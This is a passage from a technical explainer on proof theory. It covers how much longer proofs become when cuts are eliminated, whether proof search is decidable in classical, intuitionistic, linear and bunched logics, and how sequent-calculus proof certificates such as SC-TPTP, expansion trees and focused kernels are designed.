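Proof length in the example means the number of steps, not symbols. If the language can write numbers only as 0+1+1+…, the goal P(2³⁰) is over a billion symbols long. A language with a symbol for powers of 2 avoids this but needs a few axioms about powers.

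### Towers of exponentials

We can apply the doubling trick to the lemmas themselves. Let D(k) be the lemma ∀x (P(x)→P(x+2ᵏ)). D(0) is our original assumption that P(x) implies P(x+1) for every x, and D(k) implies D(k+1) because adding 2ᵏ twice is the same as adding 2ᵏ⁺¹. D therefore satisfies the same two assumptions we made about P, so we can do everything with D that we did with P.

Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, uses a sequence of formulas built in this way. Let ψ₀(x) be P(x), and let each later formula be

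ψᵢ₊₁(x) = ∀y (ψᵢ(y)→ψᵢ(y+2ˣ)).

Short proofs show that each of these holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. Taking y = 0, we also find that ψᵢ₊₁(x) implies ψᵢ(2ˣ). If we start from ψ₅(0) and work down, we get

ψ₅(0), ψ₄(1), ψ₃(2), ψ₂(4), ψ₁(16), ψ₀(65,536).

The last of these is P(65,536). With one more level, the proof reaches P(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶), and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ has 19,729 digits. The height of the proof grows only in proportion to the number of levels, but a cut-free proof needs a separate instance of P(x)→P(x+1) for every step up to that number, which is far more instances than there are atoms in the observable universe.

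Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov found the first examples of such growth in 1979. Statman's example, as *The Epsilon Calculus with Equality and Herbrand Complexity* (2019) presents it, uses a few equations that rearrange expressions and turn a short one into an enormous one. *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* stresses that the cut-free proofs in these results have to be that long, whatever procedure is used to find them.

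It can't be much longer, either. Define a tower of exponentials by T(0, n) = n and T(k+1, n) = 2^T(k, n). If a proof has height h and its cut formulas have depth at most d (depth is essentially the rank from before), then a cut-free proof of size at most T(d+1, h) exists. The standard argument strips one layer of connectives from the lemmas at a time, and each pass can raise the height from h to about 2 to the power h. For a proof of height 10, the bounds are:

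| Depth of the lemmas | Bound on the cut-free proof |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps |
| 1 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits |
| 2 | 2 to the power of that number |

Buss's paper narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds. Orevkov's examples force a tower about d/4 levels high, and later ones by Philipp Gerhardy reach about d/2. Buss rewrites the formulas ψᵢ to be shallower and gets a tower of d − 6 levels. The remaining gap grows so slowly with d that it makes little difference.

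The lower bound still holds even if the proof may keep all its quantifier-free lemmas, so the towers must come from the lemmas with quantifiers. In *Cut Elimination In Situ*, Buss shows that the height of the tower depends on how often ∀ and ∃ alternate in the lemmas. Extra layers of "and" and "or" do not make it taller.

### Boolos's argument for keeping cut

In *Don't eliminate cut*, the philosopher George Boolos (1984) asks what this growth means for the choice of a logical system, comparing two methods that logic textbooks teach. Natural deduction lets us prove an intermediate conclusion and use it later. The method of trees, also called tableaux, is cut-free. It starts from the premises and the negation of the conclusion, breaks them into parts, and splits into branches at each "or". The proof succeeds if every branch contains a contradiction.

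Natural deduction and cut-free systems prove the same theorems, but Boolos presents a valid inference for which their proofs differ enormously in length. As Aryal summarises it, the natural deduction proof takes a few pages and uses a handful of lemmas, while any cut-free proof is too long to write down in the physical universe. Boolos concludes that lemmas are dispensable only in principle. In a passage quoted in Heck's *Explosion and Cut Required* (2022), he says that "sustained ordinary reasoning" is impossible in a system that can't appeal to conclusions it has already established.

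This is a strong objection to requiring every certificate to be cut-free, because one unmanageable theorem shows that the rule would exclude some proofs people can write. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem arises, since Boolos chose the inference to make the point and the other known examples are similarly artificial. The logician Harvey Friedman, to whom Heck's message replies, gives the example of showing that induction works up to a tower of eight 2s. The proof takes about ten pages with lemmas, but without them it would not fit into the solar system. Friedman adds that finding the same effect in a familiar mathematical theorem is an open problem, because a different proof might avoid the growth.

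In a later paper, Boolos gave an inference whose proof is impossibly long in ordinary first-order logic, even with lemmas, but manageable in second-order logic, where statements can say "for all properties" as well as "for all objects". Heck suggests that if shorter proofs are a good reason to keep cut, they are also a good reason to adopt second-order logic.

### Exponential gaps without quantifiers

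In propositional logic, removing lemmas can make proofs exponentially longer. The growth never reaches a tower of exponentials, because a truth table decides any formula with n variables in 2ⁿ rows.

The standard example is the pigeonhole principle: if n+1 pigeons sit in n holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. For each n, we can express this as a propositional formula, with a letter for each statement "pigeon i sits in hole j". Buss showed in 1987 that these formulas have proofs of polynomial length when cuts are allowed. The lemmas describe the binary digits of a running count of pigeons, using formulas that have many nested connectives and do not occur in the goal.

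A cut-free proof can't use this counting argument. The goal has only a few alternating layers of "and" and "or", and by the subformula property no formula in the proof has more layers than the goal. Complexity theorists have proved that under such a limit, any proof of the pigeonhole principle needs exponentially many lines, even if it can reuse lines instead of repeating them as a tree must. Analytic cuts don't help, because their formulas obey the same limit.

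Cut-free methods such as tableaux also fail on some simple examples that truth tables handle easily, as D'Agostino (1990) points out in *Investigations into the Complexity of Some Propositional Calculi*. The article *Are tableaux an improvement on truth-tables?* expresses this as a simulation result, that no polynomial-time translation turns every truth-table proof into a tableau proof.

Four formulas that contradict one another are enough to show the cause:

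p∨q, p∨¬q, ¬p∨r, ¬p∨¬r

A tableau might begin by splitting p∨q. In the branch with p, the last two formulas lead to a contradiction. In the branch with q, the second formula gives p, and the tableau has to derive the same contradiction from p a second time. Starting with another formula leads to similar repetition. A cut on p avoids this by dividing the proof into a case where p is true and one where p is false, and refuting each once.

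To see how fast the repetition grows, take n letters and write down every "or" formula that contains each letter once, either plain or negated. There are 2ⁿ of these formulas, and they can't all be true, since each row of the truth table makes one of them false. The truth table has 2ⁿ rows, which is less than the length of the input. A tableau splits the first formula into n branches. It then has to split each of these with another formula, which leaves at least n−1 of the new branches open. Splitting each open branch again leaves at least n−2 open, and so on, so the tableau has at least n × (n−1) × … × 1 = n! branches. For 20 letters, the table has about a million rows and the tableau has more than 2.4 × 10¹⁸ branches.

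The tableau in this calculation is a tree, and its size can be reduced by sharing subproofs between branches. Two branches that contain the same letters and negated letters can continue in the same way, and n letters allow only 3ⁿ such combinations, or about 3.5 billion for n = 20. That number is polynomial in the length of the input, whereas n! is not. Sharing does not reduce cut-free proofs of the pigeonhole principle to polynomial size.

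D'Agostino's own remedy is to allow analytic cuts. Marco Mondadori's system KE branches only by splitting on a formula and its negation, and it needs only analytic cuts. KE can simulate any tableau proof with at most a proportional increase in length, but tableaux cannot simulate KE in polynomial length. So a certificate format that permits analytic cuts keeps the subformula property, and its proofs can be much shorter than tableau proofs.

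### How fast cut elimination runs

The bounds describe worst cases. Ebner measured the running time of several cut-elimination programs in GAPT, a system for transforming proofs. Ebner's new method represents a proof as a compact term instead of a tree of full sequents. In one test, a version that leaves quantifier-free cuts in place ran a million times faster than a program that follows Gentzen's steps on the tree.

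The new method was about 100 times faster than CERES on the family P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, with lemmas that another program had added automatically. CERES turns cut elimination into a search for a contradiction in a set of formulas. Even discarding the proof and searching for a cut-free one from scratch was faster than CERES in this test. Running times jumped for some goals because the automatically added lemmas were so convoluted that using them was almost as complicated as the cut-free proof.

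These speeds don't affect the length of the resulting proof. With the doubling lemmas, the cut-free proof still doubles in length each time the exponent in the goal rises by one. Ebner also tried storing intermediate results for reuse, but this made the program 10–20% slower because the same subproblem seldom came up again. We would expect few repeats when copies contain different terms.

Ebner's hardest test was Hillel Furstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which uses topology, the study of open sets and continuity. For each n, a version of the proof shows that there are more than n primes. Removing the topological lemmas should leave an explicit number that has a new prime factor. An earlier attempt with CERES relied on automatic provers, which succeeded only for n = 0, so the researchers did the rest by hand, using Euclid's proof as a guide.

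The new program extracted the number automatically. Ebner expected Euclid's answer, the product of the known primes plus 1, but the program doubled the product before adding 1. For the primes 2 and 3, this gives 13 instead of Euclid's 7. The factor of 2 came from a choice in the formal proof of the lemma that every nonempty open set is infinite. A slightly different choice gave a factor of 3.

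## Does the subformula property make the search for a proof finite?

The subformula property makes the search finite in some logics but not in others. In propositional logic, both classical and intuitionistic, a program can always find out whether a goal has a proof. In first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there is", no program can do this for every goal.

A logic is decidable if some program takes any sequent, always stops, and correctly answers whether the sequent is provable. Cut-free proofs and the subformula property don't guarantee this, though it is easy to run the three together:

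| Logic | Cut-free proofs | Subformulas of a goal | Decidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical propositional | yes | finitely many | yes |
| Intuitionistic propositional | yes | finitely many | yes |
| Linear propositional | yes | finitely many | no |
| First-order | yes | infinitely many, because instances count | no |

### Finitely many sequents and a loop check

A cut-free proof of the pump goal, (p→q)→((q→r)→(p→r)), can contain at most 2,048 different sequents if we treat each side of a sequent as a set. In intuitionistic logic the limit falls to 2⁵ × 7 = 224, because the right side is either empty or one of six subformulas.

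A program can therefore search upwards from the goal, trying every rule that could produce each sequent, and abandon a branch when a sequent repeats. If the goal is provable, the program will still find a proof despite this loop check. When a proof has the same sequent twice on one branch, we can replace the proof of the lower copy with the smaller proof of the upper copy, and continue until no repetitions remain. A branch without repetitions is no longer than the number of possible sequents, and each sequent has only finitely many premises to try, so the search is finite. Gentzen solved the decision problem for intuitionistic propositional logic in his doctoral thesis, as Dyckhoff (2014) recounts in *Intuitionistic decision procedures since Gentzen*.

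In classical logic, the search doesn't need the loop check if both premises of → left keep all the surrounding formulas. The conclusion is then valid exactly when both premises are, so the search can discard A→B after splitting it. Every step removes a connective, so eventually only propositional letters remain.

Proof search fails on the invalid goal (p→q)→(q→p). Applying → right twice reduces it to p→q, q ⊢ p, and splitting p→q then gives q ⊢ p in one branch. No rule applies to this sequent, and it isn't an axiom because its two sides have no letter in common. It also gives a counterexample to the goal, which is false when everything on the left of the sequent is true and everything on the right is false, that is, when q is true and p is false.

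### Why intuitionistic search can go in circles

In intuitionistic logic, a proof may need the same implication more than once on a branch. Let N be the formula (p∨(p→r))→r. The only way to prove N ⊢ r is to use N twice. Reading upwards from the goal:

| Step | Sequent to prove | How we got there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N ⊢ r | the goal |
| 2 | N ⊢ p∨(p→r) | use N |
| 3 | N ⊢ p→r | choose the second half of the "or" |
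| 4 | N, p ⊢ r | assume p |
| 5 | N, p ⊢ p∨(p→r) | use N again |
| 6 | N, p ⊢ p | choose the first half |

Each use of N also opens a second branch where we may assume r, and this branch closes immediately because r is the goal. Step 6 follows from p ⊢ p by weakening.

If the search had discarded N after step 2, only ⊢ p∨(p→r) would have remained, which has no intuitionistic proof. The rule must therefore keep the implication in the premise where we prove its "if" part. Cuconato (2026), in *Sequent-style tableaux for intuitionistic propositional logic*, compares this with first-order logic, where a proof may have to apply the same "for all" statement several times.

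Keeping the implication allows loops. Suppose we want to prove p from p→q and q→p. To use q→p, we have to prove q. To use p→q, we then have to prove p, which returns us to the sequent we started from. *An Intuitionistic Formula Hierarchy Based on High-School Identities* (2016) gives a shorter loop, in which a search for A with A→A among the assumptions can return to A in one step.

### A calculus that needs no loop check

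Roy Dyckhoff published a calculus in 1992 that proves the same theorems but can't go in circles. Dyckhoff (2018), in *Contraction-free sequent calculi for intuitionistic logic*, gives its rules along with a shorter proof that it is equivalent to the usual calculus. It replaces the → left rule with four rules, one for each form that the "if" part can take. Here ∧ means "and":

| Assumption | What the search does |
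|---|---|
| p→B, when p is also an assumption | replaces p→B with B |
| (C∧D)→B | replaces it with C→(D→B) |
| (C∨D)→B | replaces it with C→B and D→B |
| (C→D)→B | proves C→D with the help of D→B in one branch, and continues with B in the other |

None of these rules keeps the original implication. We can show that the search must end by giving each formula a weight that counts 1 for each letter, 1 for each → or ∨, and 2 for each ∧. Every rule replaces a formula with lighter ones. There may be several of them, but this can't continue forever, just as we can't keep changing banknotes into smaller ones forever.

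With these rules, the proof of N ⊢ r becomes:

| Step | Sequent to prove | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N ⊢ r | 7, 1 |
| 2 | p→r, (p→r)→r ⊢ r | 3, 5, 1 |
| 3 | p→r, r→r ⊢ p→r | 3, 3, 3 |
| 4 | p→r, r→r, p ⊢ r | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| 5 | r, r→r, p ⊢ r | 1, 3, 1, 1 |

Step 5 has r on both sides, so the branch closes. The other branch above step 2 is p→r, r ⊢ r, which closes too.

The formulas (p→r)→r and r→r in this proof are not subformulas of anything in N ⊢ r. Dyckhoff's calculus is cut-free, but it gives up the strict subformula property to ensure that proof search always ends. A checker that accepted only subformulas of the goal would reject proofs like this one.

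Tarau (2026), in *On the (Intuitionistic) Logic of Next-Token Prediction*, implements the rules for implication in about a dozen lines of Prolog. Given ((p→q)→r)→((q→p)→r), the program returns "false". Because its proof search always terminates, this result means that the formula has no proof.

### Finite searches can still be too long

A finite search may still take far too long. Deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For tautologies, the certificate is a row of the truth table that makes the formula false. "Complete" means that every other problem in coNP translates into this one in polynomial time, so a fast method for tautologies would give a fast method for all of them.

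Intuitionistic propositional logic is PSPACE-complete, as Richard Statman proved in *Intuitionistic propositional logic is polynomial-space complete*. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes coNP, since a program can check a truth table one row at a time, reusing the same memory.

A proof search can similarly save memory by exploring one branch at a time. It only has to store the current branch and the untried choices, even if the complete search tree is exponentially large.

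### One goal, two instances

With quantifiers, the search must also choose terms, and it may need several for the same formula. Let P(x) be "pump x is running". The following goal is true as long as there is at least one pump:

∃x(P(x)→∀y P(y))

In words, there is a pump such that, if it is running, all pumps are running. If all of them are running, any pump satisfies this condition. Otherwise, any stopped pump satisfies it, because the "if" part is false for that pump.

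Let G be the goal and c be some pump. A cut-free proof has to use G twice. The ∃ right rule lets us infer ∃x A(x) from A(t), for any term t.

| Line | Sequent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(a) ⊢ P(a) | initial sequent |
| 2 | P(c), P(a) ⊢ P(a), ∀y P(y) | weakening, from 1 |
| 3 | P(c) ⊢ P(a), P(a)→∀y P(y) | → right, from 2 |
| 4 | P(c) ⊢ P(a), G | ∃ right with a, from 3 |
| 5 | P(c) ⊢ ∀y P(y), G | ∀ right, from 4 |
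| 6 | ⊢ P(c)→∀y P(y), G | → right, from 5 |
| 7 | ⊢ G, G | ∃ right with c, from 6 |
| 8 | ⊢ G | contraction, from 7 |

Reading upwards, we first try c and reach P(c) ⊢ P(a), where a is an arbitrary pump. That sequent isn't valid, since c may be running while a is not. But we now have a name for a pump that might have stopped, so we return to the goal and try a. We couldn't have started with a, because the ∀ right rule requires a name that does not appear in its conclusion.

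If we take the two instances and also replace the unused ∀y P(y) in the second with P(b), for a new pump b, we get

(P(c)→P(a)) ∨ (P(a)→P(b)).

This is true by propositional logic alone, although neither half is a tautology by itself. If a is running, the first half holds, and if a is not running, the second half holds.

### Herbrand's theorem

Jacques Herbrand proved in 1930 that every valid first-order formula has a disjunction of this kind. The theorem is easiest to state when the goal begins with "there is" and has no other quantifiers. We can put our goal into that form by replacing y with f(x), where f is a new function symbol:

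∃x(P(x)→P(f(x)))

Here f(x) names an arbitrary pump that may depend on x, so this formula is valid exactly when the original one is. Herbrand's theorem then states that, if A(x) has no quantifiers, ∃x A(x) is valid exactly when there are finitely many terms t₁, …, tₙ for which

A(t₁) ∨ A(t₂) ∨ … ∨ A(tₙ)

is a tautology. In the example, n = 2 and the terms are c and f(c). Writing a for f(c) and b for f(f(c)) gives the earlier disjunction again.

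If one of the instances is true, then ∃x A(x) is true, which proves one direction. For the other direction, we start with a cut-free proof of ∃x A(x) and remove the ∃ right steps, along with the contractions that merged copies of the goal. This leaves the instances on the right of ⊢, and joining them with "or" gives the disjunction. The proof must not contain cuts on quantified lemmas, because these would introduce other quantifiers.

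We can use the theorem to search for proofs. We list the terms c, f(c), f(f(c)) and so on, and add one instance at a time to the disjunction. After each addition, we use a truth table to test whether the disjunction is a tautology. Each test is finite, and if the goal is valid, one will eventually succeed.

If the goal is not valid, the search may run forever. Suppose the goal states that some pump feeds no pump:

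∃x ∀y ¬R(x, y)

The instances are ¬R(c, f(c)), ¬R(f(c), f(f(c))) and so on. They are all false if every pump feeds every pump, including itself, so joining any number of them with "or" still gives a false formula. A person sees this at once, and a program could test for this pattern, but no collection of such tests can cover every case.

### Why no program can compute a limit

In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that first-order logic is undecidable, so no program can compute how long to search for a proof before giving up.

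No program can compute, for every goal in first-order logic, a number n such that the goal has a proof of at most n symbols if it has any proof. With such a program, we could decide whether any goal is provable by running the checker on every document of up to n symbols, since the goal would be provable exactly when the checker accepted one. This is impossible because first-order provability is undecidable.

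The argument applies to proofs with lemmas as well as to cut-free proofs. The tower-of-exponentials bounds on the size of a cut-free proof don't contradict it, because we need a proof with cuts to calculate them. We can't work out the height of the tower, or whether any proof exists, from the goal alone.

### Linear logic: few formulas, endless sequents

A logic can be undecidable even if every goal has only finitely many subformulas. Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, treats assumptions as resources. It drops weakening and contraction, so a proof must use each assumption exactly once. The only exceptions are formulas marked with an exclamation mark, such as !A, which a proof may use any number of times or not at all.

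Linear logic has cut elimination and the subformula property, but *Decision problems for propositional linear logic* (Lincoln, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) proved that it is undecidable even without quantifiers.

To see why finitely many subformulas are not enough, let s be "the mint is open", a "one coin" and f "the job is finished". A⊸B means that we can use up A to get B, and A⊗B means that we have both. Let I be the formula s⊸(s⊗a), which lets an open mint stay open and produce a coin. Searching upwards from !I, s ⊢ f, we get:

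| Step | Sequent to prove | How we got there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | !I, s ⊢ f | the goal |
| 2 | !I, I, s ⊢ f | copy !I and remove the mark from one copy |
| 3 | !I, s⊗a ⊢ f | use up I and s to get s⊗a |
| 4 | !I, s, a ⊢ f | separate the two parts |

Repeating these steps gives !I, s, a, a ⊢ f, then !I, s, a, a, a ⊢ f, and so on. Every formula is one of the goal's six subformulas, but no sequent repeats, so a loop check would never stop the search. We can't treat the left side as a set either, because the number of copies of a formula can matter.

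Lincoln and colleagues use these growing lists as the memory of a computer. Their machines have a current state and two counters, A and B. In a sequent, x copies of the letter a and y copies of the letter b stand for the counter values x and y. The instructions become reusable assumptions:

| Instruction | Assumption |
|---|---|
| in state s, add 1 to A and go to state t | !(s⊸(t⊗a)) |
| in state s, subtract 1 from A and go to state t | !((s⊗a)⊸t) |
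| in state s, split into two machines, in states t and u | !(s⊸(t⊕u)) |

The symbol ⊕ is a kind of "or". To use t⊕u, we must complete the proof once from t and once from u, so it can represent two machines that both have to finish. A branch closes when it reaches f ⊢ f, where f is now the final state. Any leftover a or b prevents this because linear logic has no weakening to remove it, so both counters must be 0 at the end. A proof can still discard the reusable instructions.

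The machine also needs to test whether a counter is 0. To test B, it splits into two machines. One continues with the program, and the other can only subtract from A and then stop. The second machine can finish only if B was 0.

The goal has a proof exactly when the machine can run so that every branch ends in the final state with empty counters. No program can decide this for all such machines, so no program can decide whether an arbitrary formula of linear logic is provable.

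Linear logic without ! and its counterpart ? is decidable. Every premise is smaller than its conclusion, so a branch can't have more steps than the goal has symbols. Lincoln and colleagues show that deciding provability in this fragment is PSPACE-complete. With ! and ?, premises can grow because formulas can be copied. Removing weakening while keeping copying doesn't restore decidability. *Undecidability of Linear Logics without Weakening* (2025) shows that such logics can still simulate any two-counter machine.

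### A mistake that lasted for years

Specialists have also overestimated what cut elimination can do. The logic of bunched implications (BI) combines intuitionistic logic with part of linear logic, each of which is decidable on its own. BI is closely related to separation logic, which programmers use to reason about computer memory, for example in Meta's bug-finding tool Infer.

Three published papers claimed that BI was decidable. *The logic of bunched implications is undecidable* (Galatos, Jipsen and colleagues, 2026) proved the opposite and identified a gap in each. Two of the three, including one by Galatos and Jipsen, had used cut elimination and a search upwards from the goal, arguing that the complexity of the sequents in such a search was bounded.

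BI groups assumptions in nested brackets, and the new paper gives an example in which the search adds another layer of brackets each time it repeats the same steps. The nesting can therefore grow without limit, so the search can keep producing new sequents forever.

### What a failed search tells us

These results matter for learned provers, in which a trained model chooses the proof steps or writes the whole proof. A checker can confirm a proof that such a prover finds, however the model produced it. But the goal may still be provable if the prover finds nothing within an hour or a billion steps.

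In first-order logic, better training can't fully remove this uncertainty. If a prover could find a proof of every provable goal within a budget computed from the goal, we could decide first-order logic by running the prover and checking its output. But first-order logic is undecidable, so every prover with such a budget misses some provable goals, although a better one may miss fewer of the goals that people care about.

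A failed search shows that a propositional goal has no proof only if the search was exhaustive, as Dyckhoff's procedure is when it runs to the end. A thousand failed attempts by a model don't rule out a proof, because the model may never have tried the right step.

A countermodel, which is a situation where the goal is false, is better evidence that the goal is unprovable. For classical propositional logic, one row of a truth table is enough. Pinto and Dyckhoff give a method for constructing countermodels for unprovable intuitionistic formulas, again without a loop check. In first-order logic, a situation with only one pump, which feeds itself, is a countermodel to the claim that some pump feeds no pump, and a program can check this.

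But some unprovable first-order goals have no finite countermodel. One example is to prove that some object is smaller than itself, assuming that every object has a larger one and that if x < y and y < z, then x < z. The natural numbers satisfy both assumptions, but no natural number is smaller than itself, so the goal is unprovable. In any finite collection that satisfies the assumptions, however, moving repeatedly to a larger object eventually leads back to one already visited, and that object is then smaller than itself. A search for a proof by listing instances would run forever on this goal, and so would a search for a finite countermodel.

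## What does a certificate based on the sequent calculus contain?

A certificate can contain every sequent in a proof, only the terms that the proof substitutes for variables, or as little as one number. The checker has to work out whatever the certificate leaves out. We can compare the options on a small goal, where P(x) again means that pump x is running:

∃x∀y(P(x)→P(y))

In words, there is a pump x such that, if x is running, every pump y is running. This is the earlier goal ∃x(P(x)→∀y P(y)) with ∀y moved to the front, and it holds for the same reason.

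### Every sequent written out

SC-TPTP is a recent format that can record every step. It adds sequents to the file format of TPTP, a large library of test problems for automatic theorem provers. Guilloud, Cailler and colleagues, in *Interoperability of Proof Systems with SC-TPTP*, use our goal as their first example, with drinkers instead of pumps. In our notation, with G for the goal, their proof is:

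| Line | Sequent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(c), P(a) ⊢ P(b), P(a) | initial sequent |
| 2 | P(c) ⊢ P(a)→P(b), P(a) | → right, from 1 |
| 3 | P(c) ⊢ ∀y(P(a)→P(y)), P(a) | ∀ right, from 2 |
| 4 | P(c) ⊢ G, P(a) | ∃ right with a, from 3 |
| 5 | ⊢ G, P(c)→P(a) | → right, from 4 |
| 6 | ⊢ G, ∀y(P(c)→P(y)) | ∀ right, from 5 |
| 7 | ⊢ G | ∃ right with c, from 6 |

The format allows extra formulas in initial sequents and treats each side of a sequent as a set, so the proof needs no separate steps for weakening or contraction. For each step, the file also records the position of the formula that the rule changes and, if the step involves a quantifier, the term or fresh name it uses. The checker only has to compare each line with its rule.

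Few provers keep such detailed records, so SC-TPTP also accepts larger steps and sorts all steps into four levels. Level 1 contains the basic rules. Existing programs can expand any level 2 step into level 1 steps. No program can do this yet for level 3 steps, but most proof assistants can verify them easily. Level 4 allows any sound step, even one that a checker may be unable to rebuild.

### Expansion trees

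A much shorter certificate keeps only the terms and fresh names. Reading upwards, the proof above uses G twice. It first takes c for x and calls the arbitrary pump y "a". Then it takes a for x and calls the new y "b". An expansion tree stores these choices, with a list of terms for each ∃ and a fresh name for each ∀. Substituting them into the goal gives the Herbrand disjunction from before:

(P(c)→P(a)) ∨ (P(a)→P(b))

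The checker has to build this formula and confirm that it is a tautology, which takes a truth table with eight rows. It also has to confirm that the names come in a possible order, which they do here because a enters as a name for y before the proof uses it as a term for x.

The order matters because a circular choice can "prove" a false statement. Let R(x, y) mean that pump x feeds pump y, and consider the claim that some pump feeds every pump that feeds itself:

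∃x∀y(R(y, y)→R(x, y))

This is false if there are two pumps and each feeds only itself. But if we take a for x and also use a for the arbitrary y, we get R(a, a)→R(a, a), which is a tautology.

Expansion trees can be hard to check. If the goal has no quantifiers, the tree has no instances to record, and the checker has to decide whether the goal itself is a tautology, so checking is coNP-hard. The tree can also be very large. For example, the earlier goal P(2³⁰) needs more than a billion instances.

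The certificate can also include a mating, a list of pairs of opposite literals (a literal is a letter or its negation). The checker then confirms that every branch of the propositional proof contains one of the pairs. For the pump goal, one pair is enough, P(a) in the first half of the disjunction and its negation in the second. But the number of branches can still be exponential. The list of all opposite pairs is easy to compute from the formula, so supplying it can't make the problem easy in general.

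### Focusing

A checker that fills in missing steps needs a calculus with few ways to go wrong, and Gentzen's original calculus has too many. Miller, in *Proof Checking and Logic Programming*, gives an example with a hundred assumptions on the left and this formula on the right:

∃x∃y(p(x,y) ∨ (q(x,y) ∨ r(x,y)))

Suppose the proof needs to reduce the formula to q(t,s). This takes four steps, two for the quantifiers and two for the "or"s. At each step, the search could instead take apart one of the hundred assumptions, so there are 101⁴, or about 104 million, ways to choose which formulas to work on.

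Focused calculi avoid this by dividing a proof into two alternating phases:

- In the forced phase, the checker applies rules such as → right and ∀ right, whose conclusion is provable exactly when their premises are. These steps can't lead to a dead end, so the checker takes them in a fixed order. It stores any formula that needs a choice, such as one that begins with ∃ on the right.
- In the choice phase, the checker picks one stored formula and works only on that. It chooses a term for each ∃, for example, and continues until it closes the branch or reaches another forced step.

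In Miller's example, the search now chooses once among the 101 formulas and applies all four steps to that formula. *A semantic framework for proof evidence* (Chihani, Miller and Renaud, 2016) compares the two phases to steering a robot through an office building by radio. The robot can follow a corridor without instructions but needs them in a maze of offices.

The designer of a format can choose the phase for "or" on the right. One rule keeps both halves and is a forced step, while the other keeps only one half and requires a choice. Both rules prove the same theorems, but they lead to different certificates. In the earlier example (¬p∨C)∨p, where C is a huge formula, the certificate for the rule that keeps one half is "left, left, right". The first two words lead to ¬p, which the checker stores before it returns to the whole formula. The third leads to p, which closes the branch.

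### Clerks, experts and a fixed kernel

Chihani, Miller and Renaud, in *Foundational proof certificates in first-order logic*, use focusing to check many kinds of certificate with one kernel. The kernel contains the rules of a focused calculus. Each format comes with small programs that the kernel calls during the proof:

- Clerks run in the forced phase. They do bookkeeping, such as giving each stored formula an index.
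- Experts run in the choice phase and whenever the proof uses a cut. They read the certificate and supply a stored formula to work on, a half of an "or", a term or a lemma.

Here is how the kernel would check the pump goal with a certificate that contains all the choices:

| Phase | Step | Information from the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| forced | store G | none |
| choice | pick G and take c for x | G, c |
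| forced | call y "a"; store P(c) from the left and P(a) from the right | none |
| choice | pick G and take a for x | G, a |
| forced | call y "b"; store P(a) from the left and P(b) from the right | none |
| choice | pick P(a) from the right, which matches P(a) from the left | P(a) |

The kernel goes through a complete sequent proof in this way, but it does not need to store the proof.

A badly written expert can only make a check fail or run forever. It can't make the kernel accept an unprovable goal, because the kernel applies only its own rules. For example, if an expert supplies an index, the kernel confirms that the index belongs to a suitable formula.

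A checker can accept a certificate that does not contain the kind of proof it was supposed to. Chihani and colleagues point out that a checker for matings could ignore the mating and test whether the formula is a tautology. The result would still be correct, but we would learn nothing about the mating.

### A certificate with one number

An expert doesn't have to return a definite result, because the kernel is written in λProlog, a logic programming language whose programs can try several options in turn and leave a term open until a later step determines it. A certificate can therefore omit a term, or even a whole subproof, if the checker can reconstruct it.

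Blanco, Chihani and Miller, in *Translating between implicit and explicit versions of proof*, define a format that takes this very far. The certificate contains only a limit on how many times the checker may pick a stored formula on any branch. For the pump goal, the limit is 3, and the checker has to rediscover the proof:

1. Only G is in storage, so the checker picks it and leaves the term for x open, say as t. After the forced steps, P(t) is on the left and P(a) is on the right.
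2. The checker can pick P(a) or G. P(a) would close the branch if t were a, but a had to be a new name when t was already in use, so this fails. Picking G again, with another open term u, adds P(u) on the left and P(b) on the right.
3. The checker can now pick P(a), P(b) or G. P(a) closes the branch with u = a, because a was already available when u came in. The term t can be any pump.

The limit makes the search finite. Since first-order logic is undecidable, no program can compute a sufficient limit for every provable goal, so even this one number must come from another source, usually a prover that has already found a proof.

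The three certificates for the pump goal compare as follows:

| Certificate | What it contains | What the checker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequent proof | seven sequents with their rules, premises and terms | compare seven lines with the rules |
| Expansion tree | the terms c and a, and the names a and b | check the order of the names and an eight-row truth table |
| Depth limit | the number 3 | choose among one, two and three stored formulas in turn, and find the terms |

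All three checks are trivial here, but their running times grow differently. Checking a full proof takes time polynomial in its length. The tautology test for an expansion tree can take time exponential in the tree's size. A depth limit provides so little information that the search can be far larger than the proof.

### Certificates with cuts

None of these three certificates uses a cut, but the kernel has a cut rule, and an expert supplies the lemma for it. A format that leaves this expert undefined accepts only cut-free proofs.

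Cuts are useful because many automatic provers produce lemmas. Resolution provers, for example, look for a contradiction among clauses, which are "or" formulas made of literals. From a clause with p and another with ¬p, they derive a clause that contains all the other literals. The four contradictory formulas from the discussion of tableaux need three such steps:

| Number | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
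| 1 | p∨q | given |
| 2 | p∨¬q | given |
| 3 | ¬p∨r | given |
| 4 | ¬p∨¬r | given |
| 5 | p | from 1 and 2 |
| 6 | ¬p | from 3 and 4 |
| 7 | the empty clause, a contradiction | from 5 and 6 |

A certificate can consist of these clauses and their numbers. The kernel checks each derived clause with one cut. One branch proves that the clause follows from the two earlier clauses, and the other continues with it as a new assumption. Chihani and colleagues show that the first branch never needs to pick a stored formula more than three times in a row, so the checker can reconstruct that branch with a small search.

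A format that allowed only cut-free proofs would require removing these cuts first, which can make the proof exponentially longer. Derived clauses also need not be subformulas of the given ones. For instance, clauses 1 and 3 yield q∨r, which does not occur in any of the four given clauses.

SC-TPTP and LISA, a proof assistant for set theory, also keep cut. Cut is a basic rule of LISA's kernel, and the SC-TPTP translation of resolution proofs turns each resolution step into a step much like a cut.

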